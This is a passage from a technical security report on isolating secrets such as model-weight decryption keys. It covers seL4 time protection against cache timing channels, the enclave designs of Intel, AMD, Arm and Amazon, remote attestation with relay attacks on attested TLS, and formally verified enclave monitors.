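The x86 processor in the tests had a 256 KiB second-level (L2) cache with 8 lines per set. With 4 KiB pages, that gives 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours. If the driver and the key holder get pages of different colours, neither can push the other's data out of this cache.

The kernel's own code also needs partitioning. In one test, Ge and colleagues gave two programs different colours but left them with the same kernel. One program sent data by varying its system calls, and the other received it by looking for traces of the kernel's code in the cache. This channel carried 395 bits per second. At that rate, a 256-bit key would leak in about 0.65 seconds, while a terabyte of weights would take more than 600 years. Ge and colleagues closed the channel by giving each domain its own copy of the kernel, stored in memory with that domain's colour.

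**The kernel flushes the state inside the core.** The smallest caches, called L1, can't be divided by colour. The same formula gives 32 / (8 × 4) = 1 colour for the L1 data cache on the x86 processor. The TLB and the branch predictors, which guess where a program will jump next, can't be divided either. The kernel therefore has to flush all of them whenever it switches from one domain to another. Flushing doesn't work for caches that several cores share, because a spy on another core can look at any time, not just after a switch.

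Before the processor clears a data cache, it has to write any modified lines back to memory. The more modified lines there are, the longer this takes, so the duration reveals information about what the last domain did. On the Arm board, this channel alone carried 1.4 bits per measurement. The kernel closes it by waiting until a fixed time after the timer interrupt that began the switch between domains. That time was 62.5 microseconds on the Arm board and 58.8 on the x86 machine.

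The design also blocks interrupts from other domains' devices. Otherwise a domain could set a timer to interrupt another domain's turn, and the timing of the interruption would carry a signal.

Ge and colleagues measured each channel by its mutual information, the average number of bits the receiver learns from each symbol sent. Random noise makes this figure slightly positive even without a leak. They therefore shuffled the receiver's measurements to find how large a figure chance could produce, and counted a leak only if the real figure was larger. The results below are in thousandths of a bit, with the chance level in brackets.

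| Where the traces are | x86, unprotected | x86, time protection | Arm, unprotected | Arm, time protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
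| L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

On the Arm board, every protected figure is at or below the chance level. But some of these chance levels are high, and the test for branch targets could have missed a leak of up to about 0.07 bits per symbol. On x86, the L2 cache still leaked clearly. Time protection did stop the attack on GnuPG, because the spy could no longer detect any activity by the victim.

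The slowdown was modest. Switching away from a domain took about 30 microseconds before padding, compared with 271 for flushing every cache on the x86 machine, and switches typically happen only every 10 to 100 milliseconds. Ge and colleagues also ran standard benchmark programs alongside an attacker constantly probing the caches. When the program and the attacker each had half the cache, the worst-affected program on x86 ran 5.5 percent slower. One program on Arm ran 2 percent faster because the attacker could no longer push the program's data out of the cache.

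The design requires hyperthreading, which lets one core run two programs at once, to be turned off or confined to a single domain. It does not stop two cooperating programs on different cores from signalling to each other by varying how much memory traffic they cause. Ge and colleagues argue that this gap matters less in a public cloud, where a malicious program can usually send data out over the network anyway. None of the tests involved a GPU.

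### State that the kernel cannot reset

Ge and colleagues think the remaining x86 leak came from the prefetcher, a circuit that predicts which data a program will need and loads them in advance. Its predictions depend on what ran before, and the kernel could not clear that history. When they switched the prefetcher off, the leak fell from 50.5 to 6.4 thousandths of a bit, still slightly above the chance level of 4.1.

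Even the L1 caches were hard to clear on this processor. Its only suitable instruction flushed every level of cache at once, so the kernel had to push out the old contents by reading through a large buffer. Whether this removes everything depends on the processor's cache-line replacement policy, which Intel does not document. Sison writes that the x86 and Arm processors Ge evaluated all lacked instructions for flushing many parts of the core. On some of them, the kernel could not turn off the relevant feature either, so it could not close those channels.

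Instruction sets define what each instruction computes but not how long it takes, so that manufacturers can change a chip's internal design without breaking software. Because of this omission, a kernel can't rely on being able to reset parts of the processor that the instruction set doesn't cover. The seL4 researchers therefore want manufacturers to guarantee that software can either partition or reset every part of the processor that affects timing.

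RISC-V is an open instruction set, so researchers could add the missing features themselves. A group including researchers at ETH Zürich added an instruction called fence.t to CVA6, an open-source processor core. The instruction resets all the hidden state in the core and then waits until a set time. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) report in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* that the group found fence.t closed all known timing channels on the core, added 0.4 percent to the silicon and took no longer than flushing the L1 data cache.

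Buckley and colleagues then ran seL4 on this core and repeated the test of the kernel's own code. The channel carried 9.6 thousandths of a bit when the domains shared a kernel and 0.1 thousandths, the chance level, when they had separate kernels. They ran these tests on a reprogrammable chip in a laboratory, not on a commercial server processor.

### The timing proof in September 2026

Measurements can find leaks but cannot rule them out, so the seL4 team also wants a proof. It set out this aim in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019). Predicting how long each operation takes would require a complete model of the processor. Manufacturers don't publish one, and it would be too complicated to reason about.

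Buckley and colleagues avoid this by proving that, whenever a domain is running, the parts of the hardware that can affect its timing contain no secrets from other domains. A spy can't learn from a cache what is no longer in it, however precise its clock is. The proof follows the traces that a domain leaves behind:

- Traces inside the core disappear when the kernel flushes it.
- Traces in the shared caches stay in the domain's own colours, where other domains cannot detect them.
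- The length of the flush also depends on secrets, but padding hides it.

The argument for the shared caches works only if the kernel itself stays within the right colours when it acts for a domain. Buckley and colleagues therefore keep track of a set of touched addresses, which contains every address that the kernel might use since the last switch. The set may be too large. If the kernel reads one entry of a table, for example, the set may include the whole table. The condition to prove is

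physical(TA) ⊆ partition(d)

where TA is the set of touched addresses, physical(TA) is the corresponding set of physical addresses, and partition(d) is the memory that belongs to the running domain d.

The order of the accesses also affects the caches, and it is unknown because compilers and processors rearrange them. In the original confidentiality proof, the team removed unknown choices from the specification, but that is impossible here because the hardware makes the choices. Buckley and colleagues instead proved their result for every possible sequence of accesses within the set. They assume only that the hardware's choice of sequence does not depend on anything hidden from the running domain.

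Their theorem, checked in Isabelle, shows that if a kernel meets the condition above, switches domains correctly and satisfies a slightly stronger version of the old confidentiality property, then no secrets reach the hardware state that another domain can observe. It does not prove that seL4 meets these requirements, and it covers only a single core and domains that do not communicate at all.

Buckley and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2018 design. All domains have to share a small amount of kernel data, and Ge and colleagues tried to put it into a known cache state by reading all of it at every domain switch. Ordinary reads cannot guarantee this without knowledge of how the cache replaces its lines. In the version by Buckley and colleagues, almost the only shared data left is a link to the next domain on the schedule. The kernel always reads this link in the same way, so it carries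 no secret.

Connecting the theorem to seL4 was much harder than expected. The team first added the set of touched addresses to the kernel's abstract specification as an extra variable, which grew whenever the kernel accessed an object. Many of the existing proofs assume that certain stretches of kernel code change nothing because they only read memory, but now even a read could change the state by adding to this set.

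In a September talk at the seL4 Summit, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison (2026) counted more than 125 places where the variable changed. More than 685 breakages in the proofs remained after the team had repaired others. The more detailed levels caused further trouble because the C code uses addresses that do not exist in the abstract specification, so the specification's set could not contain everything the code would touch.

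The new approach fixes the set of permitted addresses in advance. The team then has to prove the invariant that the kernel's references to objects never point outside this set. Code that only reads memory cannot break this invariant, so the old proofs about such code remain usable. For the C code, the team aims to show that the invariant guarantees every access passes a check against the set.

According to Sison, the proof of the invariant across the abstract specification was still in progress in September 2026. Apart from that proof, the team had connected the specification to the 2023 theorem, but it had not finished the work on the C code. All of this work concerns 64-bit RISC-V and domains that are completely isolated from one another.

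The padding's fixed time must also be at least as long as the slowest possible switch, or the kernel will sometimes overrun it and reveal how long the work took. Heiser reports that the team has recently redone its analysis of seL4's worst-case execution times for open-source 64-bit RISC-V cores. Arm no longer publishes the instruction timings that such an analysis needs.

### How a one-way buffer leaks backwards

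Complete isolation is too strict for most systems. In the running example, the key holder has to read encrypted weights from the driver's input buffer. It can't write to that buffer, but it can still leak information to the driver through timing.

When the key holder reads part of the buffer, the processor loads that part into the L2 cache and may remove other lines to make room. The driver can then time its own reads to find out which parts the key holder has read. If the key holder's reads depend on a secret, some of that secret leaks back to the driver. Colouring doesn't prevent this, since both domains use the same memory and so the same region of the cache.

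Sison describes tests of three remedies by Varun Sethu, a student at UNSW:

- The kernel can copy the data from a private buffer of the sender to a private buffer of the receiver during each switch. This closed the channel but added about 19 to 34 percent of overhead per page, because the kernel has to allow for the slowest possible copy every time.
- The designer can reserve some colours for shared buffers. This wastes cache, since typical Arm boards have only 16 colours in total.
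- The kernel can read through the shared buffer at each switch to hide the traces. This still leaked when the buffer was larger than a cache set could hold, because the cache replaced lines more or less at random.

Notifications, seL4's simplest one-way signals, have a similar problem. To deliver one, the kernel must write to memory that belongs to the receiver. The time this takes depends on what the receiver has in the cache, so the sender can learn something about the receiver. Buckley and colleagues point out that padding the call is not enough, because the addresses the kernel uses also depend on whether the receiver is waiting. Those accesses leave traces in the L1 cache, which the sender can find as soon as the call returns. They expect that seL4 will need a separate kind of notification for use between domains.

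The team now plans to use better hardware for shared buffers. Cheshire, a RISC-V platform based on CVA6, has a last-level cache that software can divide into partitions of different sizes and flush individually. The kernel could put a shared buffer in its own partition and flush only that partition at each switch. In September 2026 the team was still adding the padding that this flush needs.

A proof for one-way communication will also need a more precise policy. In the existing confidentiality proof, a policy that lets any information flow from the driver to the key holder lets everything about the driver flow, including the contents of its caches. The new policy has to allow messages but block cache traces. Sison and colleagues published a definition in 2023 that can express this distinction, and Sison lists the proof among the next steps.

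## How enclaves isolate memory and prove what they run

Unlike a kernel, an enclave is meant to keep a secret even from whoever runs the server. To do this, the processor blocks other software from the enclave's memory, encrypts the data it sends to the memory chips, and signs a statement of what it has loaded into the enclave.

A processor with enclaves records, separately from the page tables, which enclave owns each page of physical memory, and checks this record when software tries to use a page. Software outside the enclave therefore can't read the enclave's plaintext, whatever the page tables contain. Page tables can't provide this protection themselves because the hypervisor fills them in.

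These checks don't stop an attacker with physical access, so an encryption engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts data sent to the memory chips and decrypts them when they return. The data are in plaintext in the processor's caches and registers, which is why enclaves run at close to normal speed.

Encryption hides data but doesn't by itself reveal tampering. Integrity means the processor detects when somebody has altered a value in memory, and freshness means it detects when somebody has replaced a value with an older one. Early chips with Software Guard Extensions (SGX), Intel's first enclave technology, provided both. They kept a counter for every small block of memory in a tree of hashes, and the top of the tree never left the chip. The tree took time and space, and Intel limited the protected memory to 128 or 256 megabytes. That is enough for a signing key, but a terabyte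 of weights is thousands of times larger. Intel's later server chips protect up to 512 gigabytes per processor, but without the tree.

These protections don't stop an operator from starting the same program in an ordinary virtual machine and claiming that it is an enclave. Attestation lets the owner of a secret check that the program is running in a real enclave before sending the secret.

### One virtual machine from launch to shutdown

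*Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (Weerasena, Das and Mishra, 2026) describes how AMD developed Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) in stages. The first version encrypted only a virtual machine's memory. SEV-ES added encryption of the processor's registers whenever the virtual machine stops running, since the hypervisor could otherwise read them. SEV-SNP added protection against a hypervisor that swaps or replaces memory pages.

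All versions depend on the AMD secure processor, a small separate processor inside the chip with its own firmware. Here is how it and the hypervisor handle a SEV-SNP virtual machine that will run a model:

1. When the server starts, the secure processor loads firmware that AMD has signed and initialises the table that records who owns each memory page.
2. The hypervisor asks for a new virtual machine. The secure processor generates a key for encrypting its memory and installs the key in the memory controller. The hypervisor never sees this key.
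3. The hypervisor supplies the starting contents, usually some firmware and sometimes a kernel. The secure processor encrypts each page and adds it to a running hash.
4. The secure processor closes the launch, and the final hash becomes the measurement. The virtual machine contains no secrets yet, because the hypervisor has seen everything that went in.
5. The virtual machine starts, obtains a signed attestation report and sends it to the owner of the weights. If the owner accepts the report, the owner sends the key that decrypts the weights.
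6. The virtual machine runs the model. It reaches the network and disks through unencrypted pages that it shares with the host, so its own software has to encrypt anything secret before putting it there.
7. At shutdown, the hypervisor tells the secure processor to discard the memory key, and takes the pages back. Whatever remains in them is unreadable without the key.

The running hash in step 3 works roughly like this, where H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data:

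mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ contents of page i ‖ address of page i)

Changing a page, its address or the order of loading produces a different final hash. But the hash covers only what the secure processor loaded at launch. If that was just the firmware, the firmware has to check the kernel before starting it, the kernel has to check the next program, and so on.

The hypervisor can deny the virtual machine resources, stop it, or interrupt it any number of times. It can also remove a page from its own page tables and learn from the resulting fault when the virtual machine uses that page. It can see the sizes and times of network messages and disk accesses. On many SEV-SNP chips, it can also read the virtual machine's memory in encrypted form and detect when it changes.

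Memory access patterns are more dangerous for keys than for weights. Many models read all their weights in the same order for every token, so the order reveals little about their values. But if a signing program takes different paths for different key bits, the sequence of pages it uses could reveal the key, much as cache timing revealed keys in GnuPG.

### AMD's Reverse Map Table

Encryption alone did not stop a hostile hypervisor from rearranging memory. The hypervisor could save an encrypted page, wait until the virtual machine had changed it, and put the old version back. The machine would then decrypt the old page without detecting the replacement.

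The Reverse Map Table (RMP) stops software from using this route. It has a 16-byte entry for every 4 KiB page of physical memory, so a server with a terabyte of memory needs about 4 gigabytes for the table. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page, the address that machine should use for it, and whether the machine has accepted it. The hypervisor can change ownership only with a special instruction, and the processor checks the table on every attempt to write to a protected page.

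Suppose the hypervisor wants to replace page A, which contains a list of approved users, with an older copy in page B:

- If it writes the old data straight into A, the processor refuses, because A belongs to the virtual machine.
- If it changes its page tables so that the machine finds B where A should be, the processor compares this address with B's entry and raises a fault.
- If it also changes B's entry to match, the processor marks B as not yet accepted. The virtual machine then gets an exception the next time it uses that address.

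The last of these defences depends partly on the virtual machine's kernel, which must refuse to accept a second page at an address it has already accepted. The whole scheme also depends on the table, which sits in ordinary memory. An attacker who could write to it, or interfere while the secure processor was setting it up, could make the hardware enforce false ownership.

### Intel's TDX module

Intel's equivalent, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), relies mainly on one piece of software, the TDX module. It runs on the main processor in a mode reserved for it, in memory that the hypervisor cannot access. Intel signs the module, and a loader checks the signature before starting it.

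The hypervisor cannot edit the page tables for a virtual machine's private memory, so it must call the module to add a page. The module checks its own records to confirm that the page is not assigned elsewhere, then updates the tables. The virtual machine must accept the page before using it. As with AMD, the processor generates a separate memory key for each virtual machine and keeps it inside the chip. A hypervisor that tries to read private memory normally gets zeros, not the encrypted data.

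Weerasena and colleagues, one of whom works at AMD, call Intel's design centralised and AMD's decentralised. They point out that a SEV hypervisor still issues commands to activate and deactivate virtual machines, which the secure processor and hardware then check. By contrast, TDX sends nearly all sensitive operations through the TDX module. Intel can fix a faulty rule by releasing a new module, but a bug in the module could expose every confidential virtual machine on the server. AMD's design has a similar weak point in the secure processor's firmware.

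Google reviewed the TDX module, its two loaders and a related component of the start-up firmware. Weerasena and colleagues report that the review found 81 possible avenues of attack and confirmed 10 security flaws.

### Five designs compared

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) resembles TDX in that a small monitor manages isolated virtual machines, which Arm calls realms. Arm designs the architecture but other companies make the chips, so some protections vary between chips. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves use a hypervisor for isolation and need no special processor mode.

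| Design | What it isolates | What enforces the isolation | Memory encryption | Integrity and freshness against physical attack | Whose honesty it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | Processor hardware and microcode | Yes | Both on early chips, neither on current server chips | Intel |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | TDX module and processor hardware | Yes, with a key for each virtual machine | Optional integrity check, no freshness | Intel |
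| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Reverse Map Table and secure processor | Yes, with a key for each virtual machine | Neither | AMD |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine | Realm monitor, other firmware and processor hardware | Yes, with separate keys as an option | Depends on the chip | The chip maker and the firmware's suppliers |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A virtual machine split off from one the customer already rents | Amazon's Nitro hypervisor and hardware | Depends on the server's processor | Not part of the design | Amazon |

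In every row the customer has to trust the maker, but with Nitro the maker is also the host operator. Amazon writes the hypervisor, signs the attestation and owns the data center. A Nitro enclave can protect a key from a compromised web server or from the customer's own administrators, but the customer has to trust Amazon's claim that Amazon can't read the key.

SGX has the smallest trusted computing base because only the chosen part of a program runs inside the enclave. Developers have to split the program to use it, which is reasonable for a signing service but much harder for the software that runs a large model. Designs based on virtual machines run existing software with few changes, but they place a whole operating system in the same protected memory as the secret.

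### Attestation step by step

Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, describe the procedure in Cocos AI, a platform for computing on several parties' private data. It runs on both SEV-SNP and TDX. On SEV-SNP, the steps are:

1. The client generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, and sends it to the virtual machine.
2. The virtual machine generates a new pair of keys. It keeps the private key and will give the client the public one.
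3. The virtual machine hashes the public key together with the nonce and asks the secure processor for a report containing this hash.
4. The secure processor adds the measurement, its firmware version, the chip's identity and the settings chosen at launch. It then signs the whole report.
5. The client checks the signature using a chain of certificates that leads to AMD's root key.
6. The client recalculates the hash from the nonce and public key, and checks that it matches the one in the report.
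7. The client compares the remaining fields with its policy, a list of acceptable values.

The hash in steps 3 and 6 is

report data = SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce)

The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The public key lets the client recognise signatures made with the matching private key, which the enclave generated.

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) explains that the report's signing key stays in the secure processor, which derives it from secrets unique to the chip and from the firmware version. A chip with updated firmware therefore signs with a different key, and a client can reject reports from firmware with known flaws. AMD publishes a certificate for the signing key, signed with an intermediate key that AMD's root key has certified.

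TDX adds a step. The processor first produces a report that only software on the same machine can check. A quoting enclave, which is a small SGX enclave, then checks the report and signs a version that others can verify. Weerasena and colleagues describe the signing key as a global one that Intel manages, but Sardar and colleagues and Miladinovic and colleagues say the machine's own quoting enclave signs the report. The difference matters because anyone who stole a global key could forge reports for every TDX machine.

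The policy specifies what the client will accept. In Cocos AI, it covers the measurement, minimum firmware versions, launch settings, and further hashes for the bootloader and kernel. A mistake in the policy can defeat the other protections. For example, SEV-SNP has a debugging option that lets the host read a virtual machine's memory. A machine launched with this option would still produce a genuine report with a valid signature, so the client could detect the problem only by checking the launch settings.

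The owner of the secret can check the report directly, as the Cocos AI client does, or ask a separate verifier to do so. In some systems, the enclave instead obtains a verdict once and shows it to everyone it deals with. For model weights, the key management service that releases the decryption key often does the checking.

### What a valid report proves

A valid attestation report proves that a genuine processor of a certain type, running certain firmware, loaded code with a certain hash. This holds only if the signing key hasn't leaked and the manufacturer certified only genuine chips.

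The attestation report does not prove that the code has no bugs. A web server with a serious bug still has a valid measurement, and an attacker who takes over the server after launch does not change that measurement.

Even a client who has the source code may find the report hard to interpret. Eric Rescorla, the editor of the TLS 1.3 standard, replied to a July 2025 mailing-list message about a proposed standard by asking which properties of the code a person should look for to know whether the server's operator can see individual responses. The proposal tied the code to a key but gave little guidance on this.

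A report also doesn't show where the machine is or who has physical access to it. An attacker can own the same model of processor as the data centre and run the same code on it. In a diversion attack, someone redirects the client from the intended machine to another genuine one. A draft on attestation security at the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, attributes these attacks to reports that lack a unique hardware identifier. SEV-SNP reports include a chip identity, but the client has to know which identities belong to the intended data centre.

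*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes to prove which organisation owns the machine. It argues that diverting a client to another machine is dangerous only if an attacker can physically tamper with that machine, so a client is safe if it accepts only machines from an organisation with secure premises. This moves some trust from the hardware back to the people who run the data centre, although enclaves were supposed to remove the need to trust them.

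### Relay attacks on attested TLS

A client that has checked an enclave's report still needs an encrypted connection to that enclave. Otherwise an attacker could carry out a relay attack by obtaining a report from a genuine enclave, showing it to the client, and receiving the secret in the enclave's place. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned of compromised machines that pass off another system's properties as their own.

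Attested TLS is meant to prevent this by combining attestation with TLS encryption. In a TLS 1.3 handshake, the client and server choose secret numbers x and y and send each other gˣ and gʸ. Both can then calculate gˣʸ, which an eavesdropper cannot do, and derive the session's encryption keys from it. The server also signs the messages so far with the private key for its certificate.

Many implementations put the attestation report in this certificate, an approach called intra-handshake attestation. The report in Cocos AI covers the nonce and the server's public key, but nothing in it depends on gˣʸ. An attacker who has stolen the private key can therefore pass on the enclave's genuine certificate, choose a new y, and sign the handshake. Every check succeeds, and the client sets up an encrypted connection with the attacker. If the client is a model owner, it might then send the attacker the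 32-byte key that decrypts the weights.

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and two colleagues investigated whether different contents for the report would help. As Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, explain, they compared seven ways of binding a report to a connection. Four put a single item in the report:

- the random number that TLS itself sends
- a separate nonce for attestation
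- the server's public key
- an "early exporter", a value that both sides calculate from the client's first message

The other three were combinations of these. The researchers modelled each method in ProVerif, a program that analyses protocols under the assumption that an attacker controls the network but can't break the encryption itself. They looked for this property:

for all ev, x and y: if a client accepts report ev in a session with secret x, and a server issued ev in a session with secret y, then x = y

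In this formula, x and y stand for the session's secret, not for the numbers each side chooses in the handshake. If the property holds, a report from one session is useless in another. The researchers tested it for the shared secret gˣʸ, for the client's handshake key, and for the client's application key, which encrypts the data the client sends afterwards. A guarantee for the application key implies one for the handshake key, which implies one for the shared secret.

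All seven methods allowed relay attacks. According to Miladinovic and colleagues, no existing implementation tied its report even to the shared secret.

An attack is easier when the report contains only a nonce. The attacker can forward the nonce to a genuine enclave and use the report that comes back, without stealing any key, so the client would need some other way to recognise the server. If the report also contains the public key, the attacker needs the matching private key, which the enclave is supposed to protect.

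Cocos AI uses the stronger of these arrangements, and its developers argue that the protocol is secure if the key never leaves the enclave. The researchers reply that such keys do leak. Side channels and physical attacks can expose them, and poor random numbers can make them guessable. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw that could cause AMD's Zen 5 processors to return insufficiently random numbers while signalling success. An attacker might be able to predict TLS keys generated from those numbers.

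Both arguments seem right, but a stolen key matters more in some systems than in others. Cocos AI generates a new key for every connection, so an attacker would have to extract it while the client was still waiting. An attacker who could do that could perhaps also read the weights' decryption key from the same memory once it arrived. A system that keeps one TLS key for months is a much easier target, because the attacker could use the stolen key against every later client.

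### Fixes and responses

The flaw in Cocos AI received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, with no patch available at publication. According to the entry, an attacker must first extract the private key. *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, lists version 0.8.2 as fixed in one field but as vulnerable in the description.

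Sardar and colleagues note that the score is higher than those of several attacks on the hardware itself, such as BadRAM at 5.3, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores don't really support a ranking, because TEE.fail, another hardware attack, has no CVE, and the relay attack on Cocos AI works only after some other attack has extracted a key. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* objects that the researchers broke one way of building a protocol, not the hardware or attestation in general. Anjuna sells a competing design, but its account agrees with the evidence on this point.

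The researchers first proposed changing the message in which the server signs the handshake. This would tie the report to the client's handshake key, but they don't think any method inside the handshake can tie it to the application key. They now recommend attestation after the handshake, when both sides have all their session keys. The report can then include a value derived from those keys, and an attacker with separate connections to the client and the enclave can't make the values match. Because the connection is already open before the client checks the report, the client has to hold back its secrets until the check is done.

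Companies and standards groups have responded in different ways:

- **Cocos AI** acknowledged the problem publicly by February 2026 and planned to adopt the researchers' change to the handshake. In August it disclosed two further flaws, both with scores of 9.1. In one, the client could accept an AMD report whose data field was empty, so nothing tied that report to the connection at all.
- **Privasys**, another confidential-computing developer, published several advisories in early September and moved two of its software libraries to attestation after the handshake.
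- **The Confidential Computing Consortium**, an industry group, archived its vulnerable implementation in July. The people drafting a related IETF standard withdrew it the next day, though a successor that still uses intra-handshake attestation remains under discussion.
- **Edgeless Systems**, which makes a product called Contrast, confirmed in July that its attestation was open to relay attacks.
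- **Meta** uses attested TLS for its Private Processing service. The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed the service without finding the relay attack, and without using formal methods. An August version of the researchers' draft at the IETF lists Meta under the method that uses only TLS's own random number, while the September version lists an updated Meta specification with a nonce and public key.

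In September 2026, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, present TLSLatch, which works without changes to existing programs. It attests that the server's gʸ came from inside the protected virtual machine and holds back outgoing traffic until the check succeeds. A stolen certificate key would not be enough to defeat this, because the attacker's own gʸ would fail the check. *TEE Anchor* argues that its proof of ownership also defends against relay attacks, because nobody can physically extract a key from a machine in a secure building. This defence would not help if the key leaked through software or weak random numbers.

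## Verified software that creates and manages enclaves

Every enclave design compared above depends on a small, highly privileged program, usually called a security monitor, that controls which memory belongs to which software. This is the TDX module in Intel's TDX, the secure processor's firmware in AMD's chips, the realm monitor in Arm's, and the Nitro hypervisor in Amazon's servers. SGX does this work largely in microcode, the built-in routines a processor uses to carry out its more complicated instructions.

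A monitor does much of a kernel's job. It records the owner of each memory page, checks requests against that record, saves and restores registers when control enters or leaves an enclave, and clears memory before giving it to a new owner. It can be small because it leaves files, drivers and most scheduling to an ordinary, untrusted kernel.

New designs still rely on privileged software to manage enclaves. *PRISM* (Gülmez, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) puts ownership tags into the processor's pointers and has the hardware check them at every access. It still needs a monitor in the processor's most privileged mode to assign the tags and hash each enclave's contents.

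The recipe behind the seL4 proofs should therefore work for monitors too.

### Where the verified program can sit

One option is to verify the monitor that creates the enclaves. If the proof and the hardware are sound, hostile software outside an enclave can't read the enclave's memory. The machine's owner could still start a different monitor, so the attestation report has to identify the monitor as well as the enclave.

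Another approach is to put a verified kernel inside the enclave. Unlike the monitor, this helps protect the secret from a compromised application in the same confidential virtual machine. The work on running seL4 under SEV-SNP takes this approach, as does *VeriSMo* (2024), in which Zhou and colleagues verified a small security module written in Rust. The module runs inside an AMD confidential virtual machine with more privilege than the machine's own kernel. Because the hypervisor can interrupt the module and change the hardware's state, the proof has to treat the hypervisor as a hostile program running at the same time. While working on the proof, they found a confidentiality requirement that was missing from AMD's own design for such modules.

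The remaining option is to verify the hypervisor and rely on its page tables, rather than memory encryption, for isolation. The memory may still be encrypted: AWS encrypts the memory of all instances from its Graviton2 processor onwards, but mentions a separate key per instance only for instances with SEV-SNP.

| What is verified | Compromised application | Dishonest host operator | Physical access | Insider who changes approved code |
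|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor that creates enclaves | Stopped, if it runs outside the enclave | Stopped, if the attack uses software and the client checks which monitor is running | Depends on memory encryption, not on the proof | Not stopped |
| Kernel inside an enclave | Stopped, even inside the enclave | Depends on the enclave's hardware and firmware | Depends on memory encryption | Not stopped, but the kernel can confine a component that someone has altered |
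| Hypervisor | Stopped, if it runs in another virtual machine | Hijacked host software is stopped, but not an owner who loads another hypervisor | Not stopped by the proof | Not stopped |

### What the theorem says

Weerasena and colleagues give a definition of confidentiality that suits all of these programs. It compares two runs of the same machine, σ₁ and σ₂, in which the protected virtual machine may hold different secrets. Write A(m) for everything the attacker holds and sees in machine state m, and Out(m) for what the virtual machine exposes in that state. In slightly simplified form:

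if A(σ₁[0]) = A(σ₂[0]), the same party runs with the same inputs at every step i, and Out(σ₁[i+1]) = Out(σ₂[i+1]) after each step i that the virtual machine takes, then A(σ₁[i]) = A(σ₂[i]) for every i

This resembles the nonleakage theorem for seL4, except for the condition on Out. An enclave has to send answers to the outside world, so a monitor can guarantee at most that the attacker learns nothing beyond what the enclave has released. Researchers call such deliberate release declassification. The theorem therefore still holds if an enclave sends its key to the hypervisor in plaintext.

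Integrity requires the virtual machine to go through the same states and produce the same outputs in two runs if it starts in the same state and gets the same inputs, even when the attacker behaves differently in each run.

### Komodo

*Komodo* (Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues, 2017) criticized Intel for building something nearly as complex as a microkernel into SGX, using silicon and microcode that outsiders can't inspect and that are hard to update. It proposed keeping only the basic mechanisms in hardware, such as isolated memory and the means of attestation, and creating the enclaves in software that could be verified.

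They built such a monitor for TrustZone, an Arm feature that divides a processor into a normal world and a secure one, and ran it on a Raspberry Pi. They wrote its few thousand lines of assembly code in Vale, a language for verified assembly. Vale relies on Dafny, a program verifier, to check the proof, and Dafny relies on Z3, an automatic solver. The proof covers the machine instructions themselves, so users don't have to trust a compiler, but they do have to trust Dafny and Z3, which are much larger than Isabelle's core.

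The proof shows that the monitor meets its specification and that a hostile operating system colluding with hostile enclaves can neither learn nor change the contents of another enclave, apart from declassified results. It assumes that the researchers' model of the Arm processor is accurate and that the boot code is correct. It covers only one core and excludes timing. The prototype also had no defence against someone probing its memory, because a Raspberry Pi doesn't encrypt memory.

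Komodo's main contribution was probably to show that an enclave's rules fit into a program small enough to prove.

### SeKVM and the Arm realm monitor

Cloud servers have many processor cores and run hypervisors with too much code to verify. Shih-Wei Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, dealt with the size by splitting KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, into two parts. In their version, SeKVM, a core of about 3,800 lines of C and assembly controls the virtual machines' page tables and registers. The rest of KVM and the whole host Linux kernel run with less privilege and must go through the core for anything that touches a virtual machine's data, so the security of the whole system depends on the core.

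"A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor" (2021) proves in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq, that a small core of the hypervisor protects the confidentiality and integrity of each virtual machine's data, even if an attacker controls the rest of the hypervisor. The proof is built in layers, each of which refines the one above it, so that no layer hides a leak in the one beneath. It assumes correct hardware and excludes side channels, and the virtual machine has to encrypt its own network and disk traffic. The first version also assumed that all processor cores see memory accesses in a single order, which Arm processors don't guarantee. Later in 2021, Tao and colleagues gave conditions under which such a proof still holds on Arm's weaker memory model.

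Some of the same researchers worked with Arm on the firmware behind CCA. Xupeng Li and colleagues (2022), in *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture*, verified an early version of it, again in Coq and again a few thousand lines long. The proved properties are once more correctness and the confidentiality and integrity of each realm, but this proof was harder in several ways:

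- The untrusted hypervisor decides at any time which memory to give to a realm or take back, and several cores may issue such requests at once.
- The monitor's page tables grow and shrink while other cores are walking through them. Each core takes the lock on the next table before it lets go of the last one.
- Some of the code races on purpose, meaning that two cores access the same data without a lock, on hardware that may reorder the accesses.
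- C and assembly routines call one another, so the proof needs one account of both.

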